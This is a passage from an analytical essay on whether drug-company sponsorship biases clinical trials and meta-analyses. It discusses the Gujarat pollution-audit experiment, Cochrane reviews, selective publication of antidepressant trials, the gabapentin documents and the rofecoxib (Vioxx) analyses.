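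He admits that a few cases cannot show that money usually wins, and his own cases are more mixed than his argument suggests. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market, and CAST showed that the heart drugs were harmful. Kelsey could refuse approval, and the CAST investigators had public money for a trial that no manufacturer had wanted to run. Both cases support his proposal for independent evaluation more than they support his pessimism about evidence.

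### The Gujarat audit experiment

Nobody has randomly assigned some drugs to company testing and others to independent testing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the closest experiment, which studied factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. The auditors were nominally independent, but each plant chose and paid its own. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all.

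The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 as they were. They changed several things together:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees from the plant | 45,000 rupees on average from a central fund |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings |
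| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, engineers made unannounced visits to plants in both groups and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, whereas the engineers found 19% in that range. If the plants had been aiming to stay just within the law, the engineers' readings would also have clustered just under the limit.

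Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of the reformed plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found higher pollution readings in the reformed group. The reform had therefore changed how the same firms behaved, not just brought in more honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. They had reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator had cut off the water or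 power of about one plant in ten the year before.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a tester's incentives can corrupt reports and that changing those incentives can largely fix the problem. It cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone, because every reformed plant got all the changes together. This limitation matters for drug trials, where checking is harder. Engineers could return to a chimney within days and measure again, but repeating a three-year trial would be expensive. An institute that hired its own researchers would have to check their work in other ways, such as auditing patient records.

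### Cost, expertise and politics

Independent testing is expensive. In Gujarat, an honest audit cost nearly twice as much as an ordinary one, though an ordinary audit was of little use if the auditor had made up the readings. But companies already pay for most drug trials and recover the money through sales, and a levy like Angell's would redirect some of that spending. The harder problem is deciding what to test, since an institute with a fixed budget would have to refuse or delay testing for some drugs, and patients would have to wait longer for them.

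An independent institute could contract with the same trial specialists that companies use, as long as the sponsor did not choose them or decide what they published. This could reduce the risk, suggested by Sterne's point about companies' experienced trial staff, that an institute might run its trials less well. The Gujarat firms worked under both systems, which shows that changing who pays need not mean changing who does the work.

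Public funders have interests too. An opinion writer in HuffPost reported hearing from colleagues that during George W. Bush's presidency the NIH had rejected proposals on needle exchange for ideological reasons. This account is second-hand, but the risk is real. A government that buys drugs also saves money if a trial finds that a cheaper drug works just as well. Having several funders with different interests would help more than relying on one supposedly neutral institute.

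Companies can also press an independent body to reverse a decision. NICE decides which treatments England's health service should pay for. Howick describes how manufacturers, often with support from patient groups that industry funds, appeal when NICE rejects a drug. NICE often upholds its decision, and some of its reversals may reflect new evidence.

Bennett Holman and Sally Geislar give a fuller example in *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism* (2018). Some philosophers had suggested involving citizens in scientific decisions to counter industry's influence. Holman and Geislar examined the case of flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, which the FDA had twice declined to approve. A campaign backed by the drug's maker accused the agency of sexism, and women spoke at its meetings about their need for treatment. The FDA approved the drug in 2015. The women may have been sincere,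 but the company had helped to decide which women the agency heard. Holman and Geislar think that reformers can still manage industry bias if they treat it as an arms race and ask how a company would exploit each new policy.

Angell's institute would be vulnerable to a similar tactic. If it had existed in 1985 and picked the most eminent experts on heart rhythm, it might well have hired Morganroth, and its independent trials would have counted irregular heartbeats. To avoid this, the institute would need to choose the outcomes as well as control the money, and to include researchers whose methods companies had declined to fund.

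## Do better methods explain why sponsored studies come out more favourable?

Surveys of published research show that sponsored studies come out more favourable, but the reason is less clear because the studies they compare differ in much more than who paid. If companies got better results only because they ran better trials or tested better drugs, readers would have no reason to discount those results, and an institute like Angell's would be an expensive way to get the same answers.

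### How large the difference is

*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), a systematic review by Joel Lexchin, Lisa Bero and colleagues, covered 30 studies. The odds of a result favouring the sponsor were about four times as high in company-funded research as in other research (odds ratio 4.05, 95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51). Thirteen of the studies also examined methods, and none found that company-funded research was of poorer quality.

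Andreas Lundh then led two editions of a larger review for Cochrane. The 2012 edition covered 48 papers. According to UCSF's *Industry Funding Changes Study Results, Research Shows*, it found that favourable results were 24% more frequent in sponsored studies, and that these studies reported fewer harmful side effects. The 2017 edition, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, searched up to 2015 and covered 75 papers. It compared sponsored with other studies as follows:

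| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

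The two editions differ on harms. In 2017 the reviewers described the harms results of sponsored and other studies as similar, but the confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report reassuring results a third less often than others or almost three times as often. The later edition therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding, and these surveys are of little help in a dispute about harm, such as the one over Vioxx.

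An odds ratio of 4.05 and a risk ratio of 1.27 would describe the same difference if about 72% of independent studies and 91% of sponsored ones were favourable.

### Sounder methods and larger trials

The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers randomised patients, kept staff from foreseeing the next patient's treatment, or followed patients up. Sponsored studies more often had good blinding. If anything, that should make them less favourable, because patients and doctors who know who is getting the new drug tend to see more improvement. Faults on the usual checklist therefore don't explain the funding effect, and Bero's case for adding funding to Cochrane's tool is based on this finding. The reviewers also found no difference in selective outcome reporting, but Sterne said the tool handled this item badly.

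Good methods could also produce more favourable results without bias, because a larger trial is more likely to detect a real benefit. Suppose a drug improves symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much patients differ from one another). A trial with 50 patients in each group has about a 32% chance of a statistically significant result, while a trial with 150 in each group has about a 74% chance. If sponsors ran trials three times as large as everyone else's, they could get far more than 1.27 times as many significant results for effective drugs.

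The larger size of sponsored trials can explain why surveys find more significant results among them. It explains differences in the average measured benefit less well, because the results of small trials vary more around the true value but are not systematically too high or too low. Trial size also does not determine which drug does better when a company tests its own product against a rival's.

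### The same drugs with different sponsors

Companies may also do better because they test better drugs. One way to check is to compare rival companies' trials of the same two drugs. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another, and documented the contradictions that Howick later described. They masked the drug names and doses in 30 abstracts from company-sponsored trials, then asked two doctors who did not know the sponsors to judge which drug each abstract favoured. In 27, it was the sponsor's drug. If each drug had had an even chance, the sponsor's drug would be favoured in at least 27 of 30 abstracts about four times in a million.

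The doctors' six-point scale had no neutral score. If an abstract described two drugs as about equal but presented the sponsor's as a success because of minor advantages, it counted as a win for the sponsor. The 90% figure therefore reflects wording as well as results. Two companies can also both be right that their own drug did better if they measure different outcomes. A company whose drug causes little weight gain can choose weight as the outcome and test the drug against one already known to cause a lot.

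Some of the results favouring sponsors' drugs were probably genuine. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone and quetiapine did, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine did. These findings support two of the three claims in the title of Heres and colleagues' article and contradict the third, that quetiapine beats olanzapine.

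*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) measured the effect of sponsorship using 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It compared how each drug performed against the same alternative in trials with and without its maker's involvement. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

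Trials of paroxetine against a placebo illustrate the calculation. In trials involving the drug's maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine and 31% of those on the placebo responded to treatment, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the gaps, 14 points.

Across all the pairs, a drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in the comparison was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. The average advantage was 0.35, so the sponsorship effect was about half that size. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in their trial. The sponsorship effect was larger where every trial of a pair had company funding (0.25) than where some had no company involvement (0.16), which is consistent with each company influencing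 results in favour of its own drug.

Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs than academic and government researchers do, and compare them with weaker competitors. Surveys that lump all drugs together therefore mix bias with real differences between products. But neither choice explains the 0.17, because the drug and its competitor are the same on both sides of the comparison. Another possible explanation is that a drug's maker tests it early, when lucky results help it win approval, while others test it later and get more typical results. Allowing for the time since approval lowers the estimate only to 0.14.

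The estimate depends slightly on how sponsorship is defined. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, employed an author or appeared in an author's declaration of interests. Such ties are common. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* found them among the lead investigators of 132 of 195 drug trials published in 2013. When Oostrom excluded cases that qualified only through a declaration, the estimate was 0.15.

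The estimate is less certain for antipsychotics, where it was 0.09 and compatible with no effect. The overall estimate also falls to 0.10 when larger trials are given more weight, so it depends heavily on small trials. One would expect this if companies left some trials unpublished, since the results of small trials vary more and a company has more to gain by choosing among them.

### Choosing the dose and the patients

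A company can make a competitor's drug look worse by testing it at an unsuitable dose. Heres and colleagues found that rival companies often tested risperidone at doses of up to 10 or 12 mg a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had suggested that doses above 8 mg caused more movement problems with no extra benefit. One trial excluded 4 mg, which later became the recommended dose. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials. In trials involving olanzapine, researchers often capped the dose at 15 mg, which ruled out the most effective dose, 20 mg.

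How fast doctors raise the dose matters too. If they raise it slowly, a short trial may end before the drug has its full effect, but if they raise it quickly, patients are more likely to have side effects. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose for its own drug.

They say their list of possible biases is speculative, because only repeating each trial without the fault could show whether it changed the result. Some evidence supports one item on the list. They criticised trials that gave patients less than 400 mg of clozapine a day on average, and the later meta-analysis found clozapine better than risperidone only at doses above 400 mg.

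The choice of patients can have a similar effect. In 1996 a meta-analysis without company funding found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. As Oostrom recounts, critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's strongest supporters didn't claim it worked for such patients. Both findings could be correct, but a headline about the second would mislead people with milder depression.

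In Oostrom's data, such choices seem to explain little of the sponsorship effect. She predicted each drug's results from the trial's size, length and dose and from the patients' age, sex, drop-out rate and initial severity. Differences in these features accounted for only 4% of the effect. When she compared only trials that used the same dose, the effect was still 0.16.

The 4% estimate is a weak basis for ruling out design, since its confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%. It also leaves out the most obvious way to rig a comparison, choosing a poor competitor, because Oostrom compares only trials of the same pair of treatments. Her data also omit some things a sponsor might control, such as how closely staff monitored patients or which other illnesses the patients had.

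### Trials that disappear or change before publication

Drug companies that want US approval must give the FDA the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials of a drug, including the failures. Researchers can therefore compare what companies found with what doctors could read. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. McGauran and colleagues summarise the results:

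| FDA's judgement | Trials | Unpublished | Published as positive | Published as not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |

In the published articles, 94% of trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA considered 51% positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did.

*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives figures for each drug, which help to separate the effect of missing trials from that of misleading articles. No trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) or a slow-release form of paroxetine were missing from the journals, yet the FDA's data gave effects 10% and 11% smaller than the published ones. Those gaps must therefore come from the selection or analysis of data in the articles. For mirtazapine and nefazodone, the FDA's figures were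 39% and 41% lower.

Rejection of negative trials by journals seems unlikely to explain much of the difference. McGauran and colleagues cite a follow-up of research projects at US institutions in which journals had rejected only 6 of 124 unpublished studies, and most of the rest had never been submitted to one.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published in line with the FDA's judgement, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. This gap of 0.05 is half the gap for the older drugs, but the newer drugs' effects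 were also smaller, so the published figures still exaggerated the benefit by about a fifth.

The average hides large differences between the four drugs. For vortioxetine, journals published all nine trials, including four that the FDA considered negative. Vilazodone had two positive trials and five negative ones, and only the positive trials were published. Those five make up most of the eight negative trials that were not accurately reported in journals, so the trend might have looked rather different with another set of drugs.

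The trials in both comparisons came from companies seeking approval, so they can't show whether companies hide more than other researchers do. Oostrom's data can help answer that question because they cover both sponsored and unsponsored drugs. Among sponsored drugs, an advantage one standard deviation larger was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

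### How a useless drug gets a good result

If researchers run k independent analyses of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a favourable significant result, then

P(at least one favourable result) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

With 5 analyses the chance is 0.23, as in the earlier example of a company that publishes one of five trials, and with 20 it is 0.64. A company can also pick the best of several results within a single trial. Measuring depression on four scales at five visits gives 20 possible results. If the article presents the best of these as the main finding, a reader may see a well-randomised, well-blinded trial with a significant benefit and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

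A favourable report chosen in this way is weak evidence that the drug works. Even if an effective drug always produced at least one good result in 20, the Bayes factor would be only 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6. A reader who had given the drug a 0.20 chance of working should raise that to 0.28.

The risk in real analyses is smaller than this, because depression scores on different scales tend to rise and fall together, so 20 related tests offer fewer than 20 independent chances of a false alarm. With the usual two-sided test, half of the false alarms also make the drug look worse than the comparator. The chance of at least one false alarm in the drug's favour is 12% for 5 independent analyses and 40% for 20, still well above the 2.5% that a reader would expect from one analysis planned in advance.

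### Gabapentin and the decision to publish "if positive"

Published data rarely show whether anyone intended to mislead readers, but documents from lawsuits over gabapentin do. Parke-Davis and later Pfizer sold the drug as Neurontin. The FDA had approved it for epilepsy, and the company also wanted doctors to prescribe it for other conditions.

Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, describe how a drug company's marketing staff chose between two strategies. An "indication strategy" meant running trials to win approval for a new use, while a "publication strategy" meant running trials and spreading the results through medical journals without seeking approval. A 1996 assessment of the drug for preventing migraine recommended the publication strategy, partly because approval would come too close to the end of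 the patent. The company would publish the results "if positive".

Vedula and colleagues examined 20 trials of gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. Only 12 had been published, and they found spin in 8 of those. In an email exchange with the subject line "spinning Serpell", about a trial led by a Dr Serpell, staff asked how to make a comparison sound better than it looked on the graphs.

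The company had a report by February 2000 showing that, in another trial, gabapentin had not significantly reduced pain from diabetic nerve damage. Marketing staff wanted two favourable studies to be published first. A senior marketing manager wrote that they were "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company submitted the trial to two journals in 2002, and peer reviewers at both raised concerns about its methods and about company bias. The results appeared in 2003, in a review that pooled them with four other company trials and claimed an overall benefit. A medical writing firm had drafted the review, but the published version did not mention this.

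The company waited even longer to publish a trial in patients with nerve pain after surgery or injury. It knew by September 2001 that the main result was not significant, but the full results did not appear until August 2008. Its staff had wanted to keep the two negative papers well apart.

These documents come from litigation against one company, and some of the people who analysed them had worked on the case against it, including the senior author, Kay Dickersin, who had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs. Vedula and colleagues also point out that publicly funded researchers sometimes report selectively, and that their study did not compare these researchers with industry-funded ones. Still, the emails are direct evidence of motive, which statistical comparisons can only suggest. The emails also show that outside investigators often wanted to publish the negative results, but that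 the company's marketing staff influenced whether and when the investigators could do so.

### How much remains unexplained

Oostrom tried to estimate how much of the sponsorship effect would disappear if every trial were public. She had data on 77 unpublished trials, but many more must exist. To estimate how many, she looked at 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them, or roughly one in four. The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the rest:

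| Assumption about unpublished trials | Share of the effect explained | Effect left over, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The 77 known trials are the only ones | 20% | 0.14 |
| Each of the 77 stands for four like it | 50% | 0.09 |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, stands for four, and all the missing ones resemble the 77 | 90% | 0.02 |

Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect. This is plausible, but it relies on the last of these assumptions, under which she had to count each known unpublished trial 19 times. Only the 20% figure comes from trials that anyone has seen, and it is also the most likely to be too low, because companies have little reason to release their most embarrassing results.

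The change over time supports her conclusion. The sponsorship effect was about 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. In 2005, medical journals began refusing trials that researchers had not registered in advance, which made it harder to hide a bad result. But other rules and habits changed in the same years, so the drop may not be due to registration alone.

Some of the remaining difference may be chance, and some may come from articles that present data selectively. Oostrom left less room for selective presentation by using the same standard outcomes for every trial where she could, but she still had to rely on the figures that researchers had reported. Data manipulation is also possible, though nothing in her analysis points to it specifically.

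The paroxetine figures suggest that sponsored trials also differ in ways that nobody recorded. In sponsored trials, 31% of patients on the placebo responded, compared with 23% in other trials. Selecting trials for publication by how far the drug beat the placebo would tend to favour those with a low placebo response, so something else about the trials, perhaps the patients or the way staff rated them, probably raised the response in both groups. It is unknown whether this also widened the gap between the groups.

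Nobody can divide Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 in the same way. It covers many kinds of drugs and devices, and part of it reflects larger trials, better products and weaker competitors, which Oostrom either held fixed or found to differ little. Her results may also not apply to other fields. In psychiatry, trial staff judge whether a patient has improved, which leaves more room for influence than a laboratory test would. But it is hard to predict who will respond to an antidepressant, so sponsors may find it harder to choose favourable patients than in fields where doctors know who benefits.

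## Do reviews and meta-analyses remove the bias or pass it on?

Doctors and guideline panels choosing between drugs consult reviews more often than single trials. Random errors largely cancel out when a meta-analysis combines trials, but an error that all the trials share, as sponsorship bias can be, stays in the result.

### What averaging cancels

Suppose ten trials compare a new painkiller with an old one on a 100-point pain scale, and the two drugs are in fact equally good. Each trial has a standard error of 2 points. All ten also use too low a dose of the old drug, which makes the new one look 2 points better than it is. The error in the average of k trials is then

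error = 2 + random error with a standard error of 2 ÷ √k

A typical single trial reports a 2-point advantage with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 5.9. The interval includes zero, so a reader would consider the trial inconclusive. If reviewers pool all ten trials, the standard error falls to 0.63 and the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2, so the new drug now seems to be better. Pooling reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 2.8 points to 2.1, but it shrinks the interval much more. As a result, a single trial's interval contains the true value 83% of the time, but the pooled interval does so only 11% of the time.

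Reviewers usually check whether the trials disagree more than chance would predict, often with a statistic called I². In this example they would find nothing unusual, because all the trials are biased in the same direction.

If only some of the trials have a sponsor, reviewers can compare the two groups with a meta-regression, which *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* describes as a diagnostic tool. In its simplest form, they fit

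effect = a + c × S

where S is 1 for trials with a conflict of interest and 0 for the rest, and test whether c differs from zero. However, this test often misses real bias. Suppose five of the ten trials have a sponsor and use the low dose, and the other five are independent and use the right one. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 1.26 points, so reviewers would detect the 2-point bias only about 35% of the time. If one company paid for every trial, they cannot run the test at all.

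Missing trials also bias a pooled result. Gøtzsche (2011), in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, describes three published trials of two techniques for hernia surgery, which when pooled showed that one technique was significantly better. When researchers shared their unpublished data, there were 13 trials, and the other technique was significantly better. He gives this as an example of selective reporting by academics working independently of the drug industry, so missing trials can bias a review even without a sponsor.

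McGauran and colleagues cite a similar case, a systematic review of antidepressants for children. The published trials suggested that the benefits of some of these drugs outweighed their risks, but once the reviewers added unpublished trials, this remained true only of fluoxetine. According to Gøtzsche, NICE, which was drafting guidance on childhood depression, would have recommended antidepressants based on the published trials alone, but not based on the published and unpublished trials together.

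### Three analyses of the rofecoxib trials

Three groups pooled the trials of rofecoxib (Vioxx) and reached different conclusions, although they were working largely with the same company's data.

The cardiologist Marvin Konstam and colleagues, including Merck employees, published the first analysis, *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (2001). They had data on individual patients, some of it from trials in Alzheimer's disease. They found no evidence of extra risk with rofecoxib compared with placebo, and attributed the difference between rofecoxib and naproxen to naproxen's effect on platelets.

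Peter Jüni and colleagues at the University of Berne published the second, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, five weeks after Merck withdrew the drug. They had public funding. They used published articles and FDA files, and included only trials in people with arthritis or other chronic disorders of the muscles and joints. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier.

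Joseph Ross and colleagues published the third in 2009. They used data disclosed in the lawsuits against Merck and included only trials with a placebo group.

| Analysis | Trials and patients | Events counted | Comparator | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstam and colleagues | 23 trials, over 28,000 patients | Heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular causes, bleeding or unknown causes | Placebo | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) |
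| | | | NSAIDs other than naproxen | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) |
| | | | Naproxen | 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69) |
| Jüni and colleagues | 18 trials, 25,273 patients | Heart attacks | Placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| | | | NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| | | | Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |
| | | | All combined | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) |
| Ross and colleagues | 30 trials, 20,152 patients | Clots, or death from any cause | Placebo | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

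### Combining or separating the comparators

The results of the first two analyses are more alike than their conclusions. In both, rofecoxib looks about as safe as placebo and clearly less safe than naproxen. Merck therefore had some reason for its claim, reported by Fox News, that the Swiss data were essentially consistent with its own earlier analyses.

Konstam and colleagues analyzed the comparators separately. Jüni and colleagues combined them, partly because a statistical test found no clear difference between them (P = 0.41), but that test had little power. In their data, the relative risk against naproxen is 2.8 times the relative risk against placebo, with a rough 95% interval of 0.7 to 11, so the comparator could have made no difference or a very large one. In Merck's larger dataset the ratio is 2.0, with an interval of about 1.0 to 4.0, which is some evidence that the comparator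 mattered.

This still doesn't show that naproxen protected anyone. The ratio compares patients in different trials, and those in VIGOR, the largest naproxen trial, had rheumatoid arthritis and took a high dose of rofecoxib. Either the disease or the dose could have raised the risk.

Combining the comparators also gave VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 64 heart attacks, a lot of influence over the Swiss result. Since VIGOR was the trial that had raised the suspicion, a critic could fairly ask what the others showed without it. Their relative risk was about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2, which is weak evidence of added risk. On this evidence, Merck and the FDA had good reason by the end of 2000 to demand a large placebo-controlled trial of heart risk, but it is less clear whether they had reason to withdraw the drug.

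Jüni and colleagues had a better argument against the naproxen explanation. They pooled 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had 14% fewer heart attacks (relative risk 0.86, interval 0.75 to 0.99). If naproxen has an effect of that size, a harmless drug compared with it would show a relative risk of about 1.16, whereas VIGOR's was 5. Funding largely explained why the studies' results differed, as those Merck had paid for found a stronger protective effect, but there were only a few of these. Observational studies may also understate naproxen's effect in a trial, because many people with a prescription take it irregularly and its effect on platelets wears off quickly.

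Kearney and colleagues' later meta-analysis, which Sterne cited in the debate at Cochrane, partly supported both sides. It found that COX-2 inhibitors raised the risk of heart attacks, but that high-dose naproxen looked safer for the heart than high-dose ibuprofen or diclofenac.

### Choosing what to count

Merck's analysis used a standard combined outcome, which specialists in anti-clotting drugs had devised and not the company. Even a standard combined outcome can hide a risk that affects only one of its parts. In the Swiss data, rofecoxib made no difference to strokes (relative risk 1.02) and did not increase cardiovascular deaths (0.79, with a very wide interval). When Jüni and colleagues used much the same combined outcome as Merck, their relative risk fell from 2.24 to 1.55 (interval 1.05 to 2.29).

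They chose heart attacks as their main outcome after VIGOR had shown an excess of them. Merck's authors also knew VIGOR's result when they did their analysis, so both groups knew which choice of outcome would help their case.

The Swiss team also found that the relative risk was 3.9 in trials where an outside committee had reviewed the heart events and 0.8 in the others. They suggested that trials without such a committee might have misclassified some events, which is a plausible worry about a sponsor's trials. But nearly all the comparisons with naproxen came from trials with an outside committee, so the higher risk in those trials may be due to the comparison with naproxen rather than to the committee's review.

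### Choosing which trials to include

KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* quotes Merck's response that the Swiss study was "not comprehensive or new". The first complaint was fair, because none of the study's placebo comparisons lasted longer than 24 weeks and it left out the Alzheimer's trials, which gave patients rofecoxib or a placebo for much longer. Jüni and colleagues acknowledged the gap and said the FDA's files lacked the safety data for those trials.

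Merck had the missing data, and its analysis with Konstam influenced how doctors saw the drug. In *Current perspective on the cardiovascular effects of coxibs*, Konstam and Weir cited pooled placebo-controlled trials as evidence against a clinically relevant risk of clots from this class of drugs, but also called for more such trials. Readers of that article could check neither the pooled analysis nor the trials behind it.

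Ross and colleagues could include the Alzheimer's trials because of the lawsuits. According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, six of their 30 trials were unpublished, and these accounted for 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. The team added each trial to the pool as it finished, to see when a warning would have appeared:

| Data available by | Relative risk of a clot or death (95% interval) | P value |
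|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | below 0.001 |

The first estimate was too high, as early estimates often are. The P values for 2001 and 2002 also overstate the evidence, because testing the data again after every new trial gives more chances of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The last estimate is much harder to attribute to chance, but it includes APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug.

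In 2001, Merck estimated rofecoxib's relative risk against placebo at 0.84, while Ross and colleagues estimated it at 1.35 for June of that year. The two analyses did not include exactly the same trials, and they also counted different outcomes. Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause and accepted clots as the trial doctors had reported them, while Merck left out any death with a known cause other than cardiovascular disease or bleeding. In the two Alzheimer's trials whose deaths Merck pooled internally in April 2001, 34 of 1,069 patients on rofecoxib had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 on placebo.

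Either choice is defensible. A death from pneumonia is weak evidence about clots, so including it could attribute to the drug a harm it did not cause. But someone has to judge the cause of each death, and counting all deaths avoids relying on that judgement. An unexplained rise in deaths is also alarming for patients, whatever the recorded causes.

In November 2004, Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee that earlier trials had shown no difference in heart risk between Vioxx and placebo. ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* reports that Ross's group set out to check this statement. He had fairly summarized the company's published analysis, but his statement was wrong by the measure Ross's group used. In its reply to the group's study, which ABC News also quotes, Merck repeated that it first saw a difference in a placebo-controlled study when it learned the results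 of APPROVe.

Ross's group had a conflict of interest too. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* discloses that lawyers suing Merck had paid every author as a consultant. A reader who discounts Merck's choice of outcome because it suited Merck should be as cautious about the group's choice. In the group's favour, the data were Merck's own, so the company could repeat the calculation and identify any specific error. In the reply MDedge quotes, a Merck spokesman said only that the methods were flawed.

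### Do reviewers' conclusions usually follow the money?

One drug cannot show how often this happens, but several surveys have compared reviews by who paid for them or who wrote them.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The reviews' quality, age and peer-review status did not explain the difference. The reviewers all had much the same literature available, so access to better studies cannot explain the industry-linked authors' conclusion. The companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger, as Holman and Bruner describe, rather than changed anyone's mind, but the effect on readers would be the same.

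In 2006 Anders Jørgensen, Jørgen Hilden and Peter Gøtzsche compared Cochrane reviews with other meta-analyses of the same two drugs for the same disease. Eight of the others had industry support. According to McGauran and colleagues, these eight were less transparent, paid less attention to faults in the trials and drew more favourable conclusions. All seven that made a recommendation endorsed the newer drug without reservation, which none of the matching Cochrane reviews did. Their conclusions were more favourable even though their estimates of the drugs' effects were, on average, similar to Cochrane's. The sample was small, and Gøtzsche had some interest in the comparison because he ran a Cochrane centre.

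In 2007, Veronica Yank, Drummond Rennie and Bero found a similar gap in 124 meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs. Forty-nine of them had financial ties to a single drug company. Of those, 55% had favourable results but 92% had favourable conclusions. After allowing for other differences between the reviews, ties to one company were associated with about five times the odds of a favourable conclusion (interval 1.5 to 17), but not with better results.

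The largest difference comes from antidepressants. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues found 185 meta-analyses of these drugs published between 2007 and early 2014, and 79% of them had some link to industry. In 54, at least one author worked for the maker of a drug under review. Only one of those 54 abstracts (2%) had anything negative about the drug in its conclusion, compared with 57 of the other 131 (44%). Some of this difference may be due to the questions that companies ask, since a manufacturer can pool its own trials to show that a drug works in, say, older patients, without discussing its drawbacks. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because more than one in 54 honest summaries of these drugs would probably need a caveat.

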